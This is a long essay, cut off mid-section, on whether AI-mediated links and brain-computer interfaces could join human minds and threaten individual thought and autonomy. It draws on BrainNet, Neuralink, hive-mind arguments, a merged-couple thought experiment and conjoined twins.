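# Individual thought and human agency in minds joined through AI

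## What it would mean for minds to be joined through AI

A collective mind is two or more people who sense, think or decide together in real time through a technology that links them. The wording follows *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023), which examines how such links would affect ideas like agency and responsibility. The link can be loose, as when software pools the guesses of a crowd, or tight, as when a machine reads one person's brain and stimulates another's. The link is AI-mediated if an AI system selects, combines, rewrites or adds to what passes between the people.

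Two developments have made the idea somewhat less like science fiction. Very large numbers of people now ask the same few AI assistants their questions, and companies are building brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from a brain, write signals to it, or do both. The assistants can already affect what people believe, though only through words on a screen. The interfaces connect directly to the brain, but so far they mainly let paralyzed people move a cursor or spell out a sentence.

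People disagree about whether anyone joined to others in these ways would still think for themselves. Part of that disagreement is about words.

### Agency, autonomy and changing someone's mind

Agency is the capacity to form aims, act on them and change course. Someone exercises agency when they decide to learn Portuguese, join a class, find it too slow and hire a tutor instead. Autonomy is the more demanding capacity to govern oneself by beliefs and values that are one's own and that one can revise. A member of a closed sect who skillfully organizes a recruiting drive has plenty of agency, but may never have had the chance to question the sect's creed. A technology could therefore increase people's agency while reducing their autonomy, by helping them do more to advance aims that are not their own.

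Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that shows a smoker the figures on lung disease is persuading, but it would be manipulating if it made them up. Deception is probably too narrow a test, though. The 2026 essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, drawing on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, treats manipulation as using an informational advantage that the other person cannot detect or resist. By that definition, a chatbot could manipulate with true statements, for instance by working out when the smoker feels most frightened and saving its appeal for then. Manipulation here covers both deception and pressure that bypasses the person's judgment.

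An induced belief is one that an outside cause produced in someone who did not weigh it and may not have noticed it forming. For example, a man hears a rumor that his neighbor drinks, forgets where he heard it, and a year later is sure it is true. Everyone already holds many induced beliefs, and many of them are true. Brain interfaces would add another way to induce them. Lyreskog and colleagues worry about links that induce new desires or intentions in the receiver when nobody, including the receiver, can tell where they originated.

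### Two scales and four types

Lyreskog and colleagues sort the technologies on two scales, directness and directionality. Directness concerns how information gets into a person. Speech and writing are indirect because they go through the senses, while a device that stimulates the receiver's brain is direct. Directionality concerns where the information flows, and ranges from one person sending and another receiving to everyone in the network doing both. Lyreskog and colleagues treat both as matters of degree, rather than as yes-or-no matters as earlier researchers had, because a real network might connect some members two ways and others only one way, or deliver all the data to a handful of people out of a thousand.

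The corners of the chart give four types.

| Type | Directness | Directionality | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiMinds | Low | Low | A group chat or a social media platform |
| UniMinds | High | Low | One or a few brains sending signals into another |
| NetMinds | Low | High | Software that pools a crowd's judgments as they form |
| MacroMinds | High | High | Many brains, all sending and receiving through a computer |

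NetMinds exist in a modest form. Experimenters have used "swarm intelligence" software, which borrows its rules from flocks and insect colonies, to help groups predict sports results and diagnose pneumonia. MacroMinds are the least developed of the four. UniMinds and MacroMinds can each be weak, meaning that separate people collaborate, or strong, meaning that the link creates a new joint entity. Today's brain-to-brain links are weak UniMinds at most.

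Lyreskog and colleagues doubt that DigiMinds are collective minds, since people who solve a problem in a group chat know that they are doing it as a group and intend to. Standard philosophical accounts of joint action, such as those of Michael Bratman and John Searle, can explain this case because they make some form of "we intend to do this" a condition of acting together. These accounts have trouble with cases in which people act as a unit without any such intention. Lyreskog and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which three monkeys used brain signals to steer a marker through three dimensions, each controlling only two of the three axes. Together the monkeys got the marker to its target, though none of them knew that the others existed. Lyreskog and colleagues therefore tighten their definition so that, in a collective mind proper, collective action requires neither the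 intention to collaborate nor the feeling of collaborating.

When a million people all use one chatbot, directness is close to zero, because everything passes through eyes and fingers. Directionality is also low, though less obviously, because each user exchanges messages only with the chatbot and nothing one user types reaches another. The users have no sense of acting together, which the tightened definition allows, but they also aren't in fact acting together. They share a source, as the readers of one newspaper do, except that the chatbot answers each of them separately. This puts the case in the DigiMind corner and arguably outside the collective minds.

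A small change would move this case on the two scales. If the operator pooled the million conversations as they happened and fed the result back into everyone's answers, the users would form a NetMind, possibly without knowing it. If a developer trains its next model on the old conversations, some information does pass between users, but it arrives months late and heavily blended. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used a much looser standard in a 2017 blog post quoted by R&D World: "I believe the merge has already started." His evidence was that phones, social media feeds and search engines already direct what people do, feel and think. On the two scales, this is influence from a common source, which may be worrying but does not join the people to one another.

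### The computer as co-thinker

Neither scale describes what the computer in the middle does, and Lyreskog and colleagues accept that the computer's role may need its own scale. In a plain brain-to-brain interface, the computer only relays one person's signal, converting it into a form that can reach the other. They anticipate a further category, the brain-computer-brain interface, in which the computer becomes a "co-thinker" that organizes and optimizes what people contribute and may add content itself.

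Suppose a thousand doctors look at the same scan and each gives an estimate. Some program has to weigh the estimates and decide what to show the group, a role that Lyreskog and colleagues call the Organizer. If the Organizer takes a simple average, any of the doctors could check the result. If it learns how much weight to give each doctor on each kind of scan, the doctors can no longer see how their estimates produced the result. If it also adds its own reading of the scan, the group may end up with a judgment that no doctor made, though each of them might still experience it as what "we" concluded.

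Lyreskog and colleagues go further and suggest that people could accidentally "support" an Organizer into agency. They compare this to a patient who can make a complicated medical decision only with the help of doctors and family. An AI system that falls just short of being an agent might become one in the same way, with the connected humans supplying what it lacks. This is speculative, but the speech implants described below show that, in devices already in use, a link that interprets will also contribute.

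### Rational unity and phenomenal unity

The scales describe how people are connected, but not how far they have become one. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* distinguishes two things that people often conflate when they talk of "merging".

Rational unity is the degree to which a group shares beliefs, desires, intentions and reasoning, so that it acts as one agent. Couples often have a good deal of it, and so do some teams and companies. They can quarrel and still have it, since a single person also has conflicting desires. Nations have much less, and Danaher and Petersen think it is often hard to believe that a state is one agent, given how much its citizens disagree. Phenomenal unity is the degree to which several people share felt experience, so that in some sense they see, hear or feel the same thing. Both vary with how much people share and for how long.

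A company's board can agree about a takeover while its members share no sensations. People who share sensations without agreeing are harder to find, and conjoined twins are the closest natural example. Danaher and Petersen mention Chang and Eng Bunker, nineteenth-century brothers whose joined bodies may have given them some common experience but who had very different personalities. Lyreskog and colleagues point to twins whose brains are joined at the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, for whom one philosopher has argued that shared consciousness is possible. Phenomenal unity between people with separate bodies is so far only an idea. Danaher and Petersen take encouragement from experiments such as the rubber hand illusion, in which a person comes to feel what happens to a fake hand. The illusion shows that the brain's model of its own body is easy to fool, but it involves only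 one mind.

Danaher and Petersen, who defend merging, distinguish two senses of a hivemind society. In the broad sense, individuals together form a further agent that matters morally, and people already belong to several small hiveminds of this kind. In the narrow sense, the individuals have dissolved into the collective and nobody could recover them as separate beings. They see a continuum between the two, with no sharp line.

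### BrainNet

Nearly every discussion of linked brains cites *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018), an experiment at the University of Washington with fifteen healthy volunteers in five groups of three. The members of each group sat in different rooms and played a simplified version of Tetris, in which a block falls toward a row with a gap and someone must decide whether to rotate the block to fit. Two members, the Senders, could see the whole screen. The third, the Receiver, controlled the block but could not see the row at the bottom.

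The Sender stared at a light flashing 17 times a second to have the block turned, or at one flashing 15 times a second to leave it alone. Looking at a flickering light produces a rhythm of the same frequency in the visual part of the brain, which an electrode on the scalp can pick up, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). A computer compared the strength of the two rhythms over about ten seconds, took the stronger one as the Sender's answer and sent that answer over the network to the Receiver's computer.

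A magnetic coil rested against the back of the Receiver's head, over the visual cortex, and gave one pulse for each Sender, lasting a thousandth of a second. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a brief flash of light that was not there, which meant "turn it", while a weaker pulse produced no flash and meant "leave it". For safety, the pulses were at least eight seconds apart, and a prompt on the screen showed whose answer was arriving. The Receiver then made their own decision and answered as the Senders had, by staring at a light. The block dropped halfway, the Senders saw what the Receiver had done, and the procedure ran a second time so that they could correct a mistake.

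The groups got an average of 13 out of 16 blocks right (81.25%), where guessing would give 8. To make the task harder, Jiang and colleagues had the software reverse one randomly chosen Sender's answer in ten of the sixteen trials. Over the session, Receivers' decisions followed the reliable Sender more and more closely but showed no such trend for the other Sender. So Receivers were still judging their sources, using only the flashes and the results of earlier rounds.

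Very little information passed. Each message was a single yes or no, which is one bit. To find out how much of that bit survived the journey, Jiang and colleagues calculated the mutual information between a Sender's decision *s* and the Receiver's decision *r*:

MI = Σ p(r,s) · log₂ [ p(r,s) / ( p(r) · p(s) ) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. The result is 0 if the two decisions are unrelated, and 1 if yes and no are equally common and each decision fully determines the other. It was 0.336 for the reliable Senders and 0.051 for the sabotaged ones. A yes-or-no channel that is right 83% of the time gives a result of about 0.336.

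*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the information throughput of human behavior at about 10 bits per second. BrainNet needed ten seconds to read the Senders and eight more between the pulses, so even a perfect run would have delivered two bits in eighteen seconds. That is roughly a hundredth of the human rate and far slower than talking.

The Receiver perceived only a flash whose meaning the experimenters had explained beforehand, so none of the Senders' thinking reached the Receiver. The Receiver interpreted the flash consciously, as one might interpret a tap on the shoulder. The Senders watched the result on a screen, so the second round of feedback did not enter their brains directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the low bit rate and the disproportionate amount of equipment the experiment took.

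BrainNet has nonetheless remained the standard example. The survey *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) still uses it to introduce an "Internet of Brains", and presents sixth-generation mobile networks as what will make such ideas practical. That seems to misidentify the bottleneck. BrainNet's delays came from reading a faint rhythm through the skull and from the safety limits on magnetic pulses, which a faster radio link would not change.

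### The exocortex

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe what a much deeper link might require. They start from the brain's two hemispheres, which they treat as two thinking systems in close contact through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibers. Surgeons have sometimes cut this bundle, and on their reading of the research, the operation leaves two conscious minds in one skull, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention. They reason that connecting two people's brains densely enough should do the reverse and turn two minds into one. They guess that this would take a number of connections of a similar order of magnitude, "probably at least millions".

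Two people who connected their brains directly in this way would probably have only one focus of conscious attention between them, because biological brains seem to support only one at a time. That is a drawback even for people who want to merge. Sotala and Valpola therefore propose an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that would work with it as seamlessly as the brain's own parts work with each other. Each person would first get used to their own exocortex, and the devices would then connect to one another. In principle, several streams of attention could run at once and draw on shared memories. An economist linked to a physicist could notice a parallel between their fields that neither would have known to ask about.

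The proposal rests on three assumptions. The first is that most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs variations of a single algorithm, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different ones. As evidence, Sotala and Valpola cite experiments in which researchers rerouted nerve fibers from the eyes to the hearing area of young animals, and the area developed visual representations. The second is that science already understands roughly how attention arises. On the model they favor, called biased competition, each patch of cortex has several possible interpretations of its input, and the one that gets the most support from neighboring patches wins. Agreement spreads until most of the cortex represents the same thing. An exocortex would count as part of the mind once it and the brain could each influence which interpretations win in the other. The third is that the cortex can move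 information from one area to another, as it does when memories that form in the hippocampus gradually move elsewhere.

The connection would do nothing at first, because the brain and the device would have to learn to interpret each other's signals. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take days at the very least and more likely months or years. They admit to glossing over many implementation details, and some of the gaps are large. Researchers disagree about how uniform the cortex is, and adult brains have lost much of the flexibility that the animal experiments relied on. The claim that the remaining problem is "merely one of scaling up" existing methods is easiest to judge by how those methods have developed since.

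### What implants can read and write in late 2026

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, is the best-known maker of brain implants. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received a device in January 2024. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The electrodes detect nearby neurons firing, and software turns the pattern for an intended hand movement into cursor movement. More than thirty people have since taken part in the company's studies. On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage test that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant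 remains investigational.

Speech implants read something closer to language. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a system in which electrodes record from the brain areas that plan and control speech movements, a neural network estimates which sounds the patient is trying to make, and a language model assembles the most likely sentence. The system reached 62 words a minute and got 23.8% of the words wrong. The essay compares this to mending a broken wire between intention and action, and says the patient's private thoughts stay untouched because they depend on other brain regions.

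That is fair for these implants, but it does not hold for every method. The essay also reports that researchers have used brain scans of higher areas, with no implant, to reconstruct the gist of language that people heard or imagined, although the participants could spoil the result by deliberately thinking of something else. In the speech system, the language model's predictions help choose the word when the signal is ambiguous, so the AI is a co-thinker on a very small scale, supplying a small part of what the patient "says".

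Writing to the brain is cruder than reading from it. Karl Deisseroth, who shared the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine for a method of controlling neurons with light, says in Inside BCI's *Nobel laureate Karl Deisseroth says light-based brain-computer interfaces...* (2026) that present interfaces mostly record and only in some cases stimulate. The most developed form of stimulation inside the brain treats disorders such as Parkinson's disease. An implant detects a brain rhythm associated with the symptoms and adjusts its current to suppress it. Experimental versions for depression act on circuits involved in mood. Such devices can change how a person moves or feels, but they adjust brain activity without conveying a message. Cochlear implants carry rich content, including speech, through 16 to 22 electrodes, but they deliver it to the auditory nerve, so the wearer hears a sentence and can disbelieve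 it like any other.

When Sotala and Valpola wrote, a leading implant had 96 electrodes. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) puts the coverage of a thousand electrodes at no more than 0.001% of the brain, though Aleph is developing a rival method and has an incentive to stress this limit. A thousand electrodes is a thousandth of Sotala and Valpola's bare minimum, and the corpus callosum has about 200,000 times as many nerve fibres.

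Some companies hope to avoid electrodes. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, started in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and others. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the company plans to put proteins into neurons so that ultrasound can detect their activity across much of the brain, and perhaps alter it. Most of the technology does not yet exist in usable form. For example, no current gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough. The co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take "many years". Aleph's ultrasound, sent through an intact skull, has so far produced detailed pictures of blood vessels.

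Neuralink has obtained a patent on a brain interface that resembles the exocortex. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons grown outside the body and laid on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A device would read these neurons with a camera or electrodes and write to them with light. The patent is not evidence that the interface works in people.

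These devices are a long way from shared thought. None of them carries a belief, a memory or an idea from one person's brain to another's. More electrodes alone would not change that, because someone would also have to know what pattern of activity amounts to a given belief in a particular brain. One of Merge Labs' stated aims, quoted by Dataconomy, is to "deepen our connection with each other". OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes a nearer prospect, an AI system between a person's brain and the outside world that would "interpret intent" from limited, noisy signals.

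## The case that a shared mind would suppress individual thought

A dictator who could write to everyone's brain implant would threaten individual thought. A subtler worry is that a shared mind would suppress it with nobody in charge, even if everyone had joined willingly. Members might adjust to one another until they all held the same views, or merge so completely that they were no longer separate people.

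### Whether individuals could keep control

Sirois, in *The Singularity of the Human Hive Mind*, an essay in the magazine Philosophy Now from 2020, makes this argument about the internet. Sirois defines a hive mind as an awareness that forms from communication between individual minds but differs from each of them. People online already copy and repost much more than they create, and on this account they are starting to act like neurons passing on a signal. Sirois then asks whether they could control what they are becoming, and doubts it. The argument has roughly four premises:

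1. Individuals could keep control inside a hive mind only if the members widely wanted them to.
2. Control that depends on what the collective wants is not individual control.
3. Connection makes people less aware that a group needs individual voices, so the desire for individuality fades.
4. Dissent fades along with that desire, and nobody inside notices.

If all four hold, the process could continue until a single awareness had consumed individual thinking.

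One user can close their account without anyone's permission, even though they cannot make a platform tolerate dissent that nearly everyone else wants to punish. Sirois accepts that people who wanted to remain individuals could reject the connection altogether, but thinks it very unlikely that they will. That is a prediction about what people will choose, so they would still have a choice. The premise would be stronger for a link that people could not easily give up, for instance because their jobs or memories had come to depend on it.

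People can have individual control even when that control depends on others. A journalist's freedom to criticize the government depends on enough citizens wanting a free press, but the journalist still writes the articles. Almost every freedom depends on other people in this way, so the claim that dependent control is no control would imply that people have individual control of almost nothing. Such freedoms are fragile, though, and a shared mind would add a danger that the journalist does not face. When the public turns against the press, the journalist still wants to publish, but in a shared mind a change in what the others want might also change what the dissenter wants.

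The argument depends mostly on the claim that the desire for individuality fades. Sirois offers only thin evidence for this, namely online mobs that attack people for violating a community's values. Mobs silence people, but their targets usually know that they disagree with the mob, and may disagree more bitterly afterwards. Hoel (2025), in *Pluribus and Our Age of Hive Minds*, applies the term "hive mind" to both social media and language models. Hoel describes loving such a thing while knowing that "you must live to appease it, and so hate it", but someone who hates what they have to appease still has a mind of their own.

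Silence could turn into agreement over the years, since people who never hear an objection are less likely to think of it. But convenience may be more likely than silence to weaken independent thought. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) imagines an office worker who stops in the middle of a presentation, troubled that she has not completed a complex thought unaided for a long time. An AI digest interprets the news for her each morning, software sorts her documents and finishes her searches, and her reasoning has slowly come to follow the suggestions. The story is invented, so it is not evidence that this happens. It does describe how independent thought could weaken without social pressure or coercion, although the worker in the story notices the change.

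Sirois's last premise, that nobody inside would notice, makes the argument hard to test. One would expect members to seem contented whether the hive mind had absorbed them or done them no harm. Outsiders could test it better by comparing what people wrote before they joined with what they said later, or by questioning people who had disconnected. Sirois allows that humanity may split into several hive minds or eventually go back to individualism, and in either case there would be outsiders to make the comparison.

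Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, makes a more recent argument that does not depend on anyone's desires fading. She says that AI systems are becoming "hyperintelligent", a category that includes systems far better than humans at some things and much worse at others. She predicts that one or more of them will become what she calls a global brain, with a worldwide presence that takes in, or cooperates with, the leading apps and search engines. People who exchange information with it in both directions, even just through a phone, become its nodes. She thinks that hyperintelligent systems and human nodes already exist. It is hard to tell whether a global brain does too, because it could have hidden capacities, but she expects one within five to ten years. It might form when services from rival companies organize themselves into a larger system that none of the companies intended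 or understands.

All of this could be true while everyone still thought for themselves. Schneider defines a node as something that supplies information or does some processing for the system and gets feedback in return. A trader has much the same relationship with a stock market. Markets influence what traders think, sometimes disastrously, but traders still disagree, and they make money by doing so. For the global brain to suppress individual thought, its influence on people would have to be much stronger or more uniform than a market's influence on traders, and we can't determine whether it is from the definition of a node.

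### One agent or several

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who debated mind-merging with Danaher in 2021, posed a dilemma. A merger would produce either one agent or several agents sharing one mind, and individuals could fare badly in either case.

If a shared mind is one agent, its members are its parts, and an agent may want to get rid of parts it judges useless or unpleasant. People try to rid themselves of bad habits and painful memories, and nobody thinks a habit has a right to stay. A merged mind might take the same view of a member who was slow or gloomy. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) ask a similar question about bodies, namely whether a merged couple could justifiably "sacrifice" one of their two bodies and leave it unused.

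However, discarding a member wrongs them only if they are still a separate person. If the merger has dissolved everyone, the collective is dropping a trait, like a person who stops being shy. The danger therefore seems greatest partway along the continuum that Danaher and Petersen describe, where the group already decides as one but its members can still suffer from the decisions.

Several agents who shared one mind would each have interests of their own, including an interest in keeping some thoughts private, but they would have no private place to keep them. People work out what they believe partly by trying out ideas that they would not want anyone to hold them to, and a doubt about the group would be hard to develop if the group heard it as soon as it formed. Sirois's argument requires the desire to dissent to disappear, but on this reading the desire could survive and still never grow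 into an opinion.

Zohny and Savulescu list the loss of mental privacy among the harms of merging, and think that even people who consented to it might feel constantly scrutinized. They worry less about shared memories. One linked partner may want to tell a friend about an experience that the other wants to keep private, but Zohny and Savulescu see this as the same problem any couple has after a trip together, and they expect the partners to balance their interests in the usual way. That seems right for an experience both people knew they were sharing, but it is less helpful for a passing thought that one of them never meant to share. A link that sent only what its users chose to send would avoid most of this problem, but it would be a much shallower merger.

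Nyholm's remaining risk, that rival group minds might become more opposed to each other, applies on either reading. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, gives some reason to take this seriously. People in groups adopt one another's posture, mood and norms, but mostly in groups they already identify with. Matthews sees little reason to expect that linking minds directly would make people more open, since social media has had mixed results. If a few companies sold incompatible systems, a person's choice of device could also help decide whose minds they could join.

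The research on alignment concerns people with no link between their brains, so it is only suggestive. Rivalry would also be odd support for Sirois, since a world of hostile group minds would contain plenty of disagreement. But very little of that disagreement might be available to the individual, because someone who doubted their own group could find that the only alternative was the enemy's view.

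### Sarah and her partner

Zohny and Savulescu examine these harms at the smallest scale, between two people who both consented. They imagine a patient named Sarah, who tells her new therapist that she is in a "neuro-enhanced relationship". She and her partner wear headbands that record their brain activity. An algorithm recognizes the patterns for a few messages, such as "yes", "no" and "I love you", and an earpiece speaks each one to the other person in a cloned version of the sender's voice. Implants under the skin signal emotions through warmth and vibration. During the session Sarah feels her right palm grow warm, which means her partner is picturing himself holding her hand. The couple also treat each other's low moods by passing a weak current through the scalp (transcranial direct current stimulation). Zohny and Savulescu think existing technology could in principle do all of this.

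Sarah and her partner are hardly more merged than any other couple, and they can take the equipment off. Zohny and Savulescu place them near one end of a spectrum that starts with "connected companions", who text and call each other. A "harmonized pair", somewhat further along than Sarah and her partner, would pass some thoughts and feelings directly between their brains but remain two people. At the far end is the "singular duo", a single psychology with traits and memories from both people. How merged a couple are depends on how much information they share, how long the link lasts, how much control each person keeps, and whether one of them needs the other's brain to do something like recall a memory.

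Whether each person survives a merger depends mostly on its speed. Zohny and Savulescu use the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering yesterday or carrying out a plan made last week. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links. An old woman may be continuous with the child she once was, even if she has forgotten her childhood, because each year of her life was connected to the next. A sudden merger could leave the chain unbroken but destroy most of the direct links, which Zohny and Savulescu describe as a kind of death. A gradual merger might preserve both, but it is harder to notice and object to, so the pace that best protects a person's identity may also give them the least chance to reconsider.

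The other serious harm is psychological domination. One partner might be "locked out", so that the other decides what the pair says and does. This could presumably happen without malice, if one partner was more forceful. In Zohny and Savulescu's example, the domination is deliberate. Whenever Sarah begins to question the relationship, her partner secretly stimulates brain regions involved in emotion and decision-making. She feels more attached to him and less inclined to take a risk, and assumes the change of heart is her own.

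Scalp stimulation would be a poor way to do this. Its effects on mood and judgment are small and inconsistent, and the amygdala, one of the partner's targets, lies deep in the brain. The example is still useful because it shows what would be new. Unlike the victim of an ordinary controlling partner, Sarah has no threats or insults to remember. Zohny and Savulescu point out that the technology could also make the abuse easier to prove. Ordinary coercive control leaves little record, but the law could require manufacturers to show users exactly how the interface was operating and to warn them of unauthorized use. That protection would fail if the partner hacked the software, and it would not detect a slow drift toward the stronger personality if every use was authorized.

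Despite these harms, Zohny and Savulescu think that medical ethics can still focus on the individual. If Sarah's partner is dominating her, the therapist should try to restore her autonomy, and if the two have become a singular duo, the therapist has one patient. But these cases are hard to tell apart. A pair who always speak with one voice might be a single mind, or they might be one person speaking and another who no longer can. Zohny and Savulescu acknowledge a similar possibility when they say that a singular duo might contain two consciousnesses, only one of which can report its experience.

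### Whether the person would survive

Schneider asks the question about identity for a person who merges with AI instead of with another human. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, she warns that people who radically enhance their brains might end their own lives without realizing it.

Replacing parts of a person's brain with microchips could end that person's existence in two ways. First, nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would leave something that behaved like the person but felt nothing. Second, even if microchips can support consciousness, the resulting conscious being might be somebody else. That depends on what a person is. If a person is essentially a particular body and brain, replacing too much of the brain is fatal. But the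 futurist Ray Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of memories and mental organization, which could in principle continue in a computer. Some philosophers and many Buddhists think there is no self at all, in which case the replacement could not destroy one.

Schneider argues against the pattern view with an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to scan his brain and transfer him into an android. After the scan he finds himself still in the machine and still ill, while an android with all his memories begins a new life. Both have Jake's pattern, but they are two beings and there was only one Jake, so having the pattern cannot be enough to make someone Jake. One could also require that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. The man in the scanner meets this requirement and the android does not, but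 in that case uploading never saves anybody.

This argument works well against copying a mind. It has much less force against joining minds, because two people who link their brains make no copy, and each brain stays where it was. The exocortex that Sotala and Valpola proposed would likewise begin as an addition to the brain. Schneider's more general point about uncertainty still applies to joining minds. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Horgan asked her which enhancements she would eagerly accept herself. She answered that she would accept all sorts if she knew she would still be herself afterwards. Because she didn't know, she would keep to slow, biological ones. She was especially wary of an imaginary product called "Merge", which would move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. The story of Jake doesn't rule out such a gradual process, but if people are their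 brains, the customer would die at some point during it, possibly without anyone knowing when.

Danaher and Petersen defend merging, but they compare a merger that dissolves the individual to voluntary euthanasia. They add that the comparison may be too harsh, because parts of the person, including some of their capacity to feel, would continue inside the collective. They take this as a point in favor of allowing people to join, though someone who mainly wants to go on existing could reasonably see it as a reason to stay out.

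### Couples, teams and conjoined twins

The arguments so far concern minds that nobody has built. The people whose lives are most closely joined today mostly seem to remain distinct individuals. Two spouses can raise children and run a business together for forty years and still vote for different parties. If such a couple can still count as one agent, as Danaher and Petersen hold, then cooperation need not lead to uniformity. But spouses and teammates are evidence only about loosely joined minds, because they communicate mostly in words, which the listener can doubt, and they can spend time apart.

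Conjoined twins whose brains connect are a better test. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in 2006, are joined at the head. A thin strand of tissue appears to connect one girl's thalamus to the other's, so what one senses may also reach her sister. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes five days with the family when the girls were four. When one gulped her juice, the other clutched her own stomach and said "Whoa!" In an earlier test, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana, and electrodes picked up a strong response over the visual area of Krista's brain. The test also worked with the girls' roles reversed.

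The girls nonetheless had different characters. Their mother found Tatiana more lighthearted and Krista "more of the bully". The most informative difference may be in their tastes. Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana hated it, which the family discovered when Tatiana tried to scrape it off her tongue while Krista was eating it. If the family understood this correctly, the same taste reached both girls and each judged it for herself. A later profile in Maclean's, *'God made it so they would never have to be alone'*, reported the same quarrel over ketchup when they were nine and described "distinct personalities". By then Krista was physically stronger and Tatiana more intellectually dominant.

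Krista and Tatiana remained individuals in this case, but without privacy from each other. At a restaurant dinner, Dominus watched Krista bite into a chicken finger and Tatiana burst into tears at the taste. Tatiana crawled under the table, begging to hide, while Krista pulled her back and tried to push the food into her mouth. This resembles the second half of Nyholm's dilemma, in which there are two agents with no barrier between them. At bedtime, Dominus also had the impression that Krista sometimes became a sturdy girl carrying an appendage, and wondered where Tatiana had gone. This was only an impression, but being "locked out" might look roughly like that from outside.

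The evidence about the link is weak. The neurosurgeon never published the strobe test, and by 2011 nobody had done a controlled study. The twins' mother is convinced that they can talk to each other silently, but as far as Zohny and Savulescu know, nobody has tested this. David Carmel, a neuroscientist whom Dominus consulted, suggested that each girl might just be picking up tiny movements of the other's body. If he is right, the twins' separate personalities are easy to explain but are little evidence about linked minds.

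If the link is real, it probably carries sensations more than decisions. Peter Freed, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Dominus to imagine the secretaries at two investment banks sharing visitors and memos without their bosses' permission. Each boss would still be in charge, though increasingly frustrated. A link between the regions that weigh evidence and form intentions, or one with as many fibers as the corpus callosum, might have quite different effects.

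Todd Feinberg, a psychiatrist who studies the self, still sees grounds for optimism. He notes that people whose hemispheres surgeons have separated feel and act like one person, and that the Hogan twins, whose brains are joined, each act like a whole person too. In his words, "the brain wants to unify." But split-brain patients are not always so unified. Zohny and Savulescu describe a boy whose left hemisphere wanted to be a draftsman while his right hemisphere wanted to race cars. Feinberg may still be right that a brain tends to build one self out of whatever reaches it. The twins' brains, however, developed with the connection from before birth and may have learned to filter it. An adult who joined a shared mind would have a settled personality but no such filter, and nobody knows which would matter more.

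The twins do offer evidence about Sirois's claim that connection wears away the desire to be an individual. One morning their mother dressed Krista in gray and Tatiana in pink. "I am just me," Krista announced, and Tatiana said the same. Dominus never heard either of them say "we". Insisting on being separate evidently didn't keep Krista from dreading being alone. When Tatiana had a severe seizure in 2015, according to Maclean's, Krista could no longer feel her and cried out in terror that her sister was dead.

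Ladan and Laleh Bijani, Iranian twins also joined at the head, wanted separate lives enough to accept even odds of dying in surgery at 29, and both died. They still wanted to be individuals after 29 years of sharing every moment, although nothing suggests that their brains exchanged signals as the Hogans' may do. Dominus, citing a history by Alice Dreger, reports that as of 2011 they were the only conjoined twins ever to have chosen separation as adults. The others may have been happy as they were, or afraid of the operation. Sirois would presumably suspect that some of them had lost the ability to want separation.

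## The case that whoever controls the link could control belief

The harms that Sirois and Nyholm describe can happen without anyone intending them, but a link between minds would also run through equipment that somebody designs, sells and updates, and those people might use it to control what others believe. The designer decides where an implant can read from the brain and where it can write, and the manufacturer can change the software long after the surgery. Futurism's *Brain Hacking* reports that 27 neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers warned in *Nature* that interfaces could offer "corporations, hackers, governments or anyone else" new ways to manipulate people. Many implants depend on wireless connections, which hackers could exploit. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes "brainjacking", in which an attacker steals a patient's brain data or alters the stimulation.

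To control a belief through an implant, someone would have to read a person's state of mind, work out what would change it, deliver the change, and have the person accept the result as their own. Researchers have managed some version of each step, but mostly with movements and moods.

### Four steps to an induced belief

Speech implants are the most impressive brain-reading devices so far, but they detect attempts to move the mouth and tongue. A belief is not an attempt to do anything, and someone can hold one for years while hardly ever thinking about it. Rafferty (2021) argues in the Journal of Futures Studies that brain interfaces could entrench dictators, and cites experiments that come somewhat closer to detecting beliefs. In one, researchers estimated from two channels of scalp recordings whether a person's emotion was positive or negative. In another, a consumer headset picked up signs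 that people had seen something before, even though they could not consciously remember it.

Rafferty expects future devices to detect both what a person is thinking about and how they feel about it, and so reveal their attitude toward it. These readings could easily mislead, because a loyal citizen may feel afraid when thinking of the president, and a dissident may feel cheerful while imagining the president's funeral.

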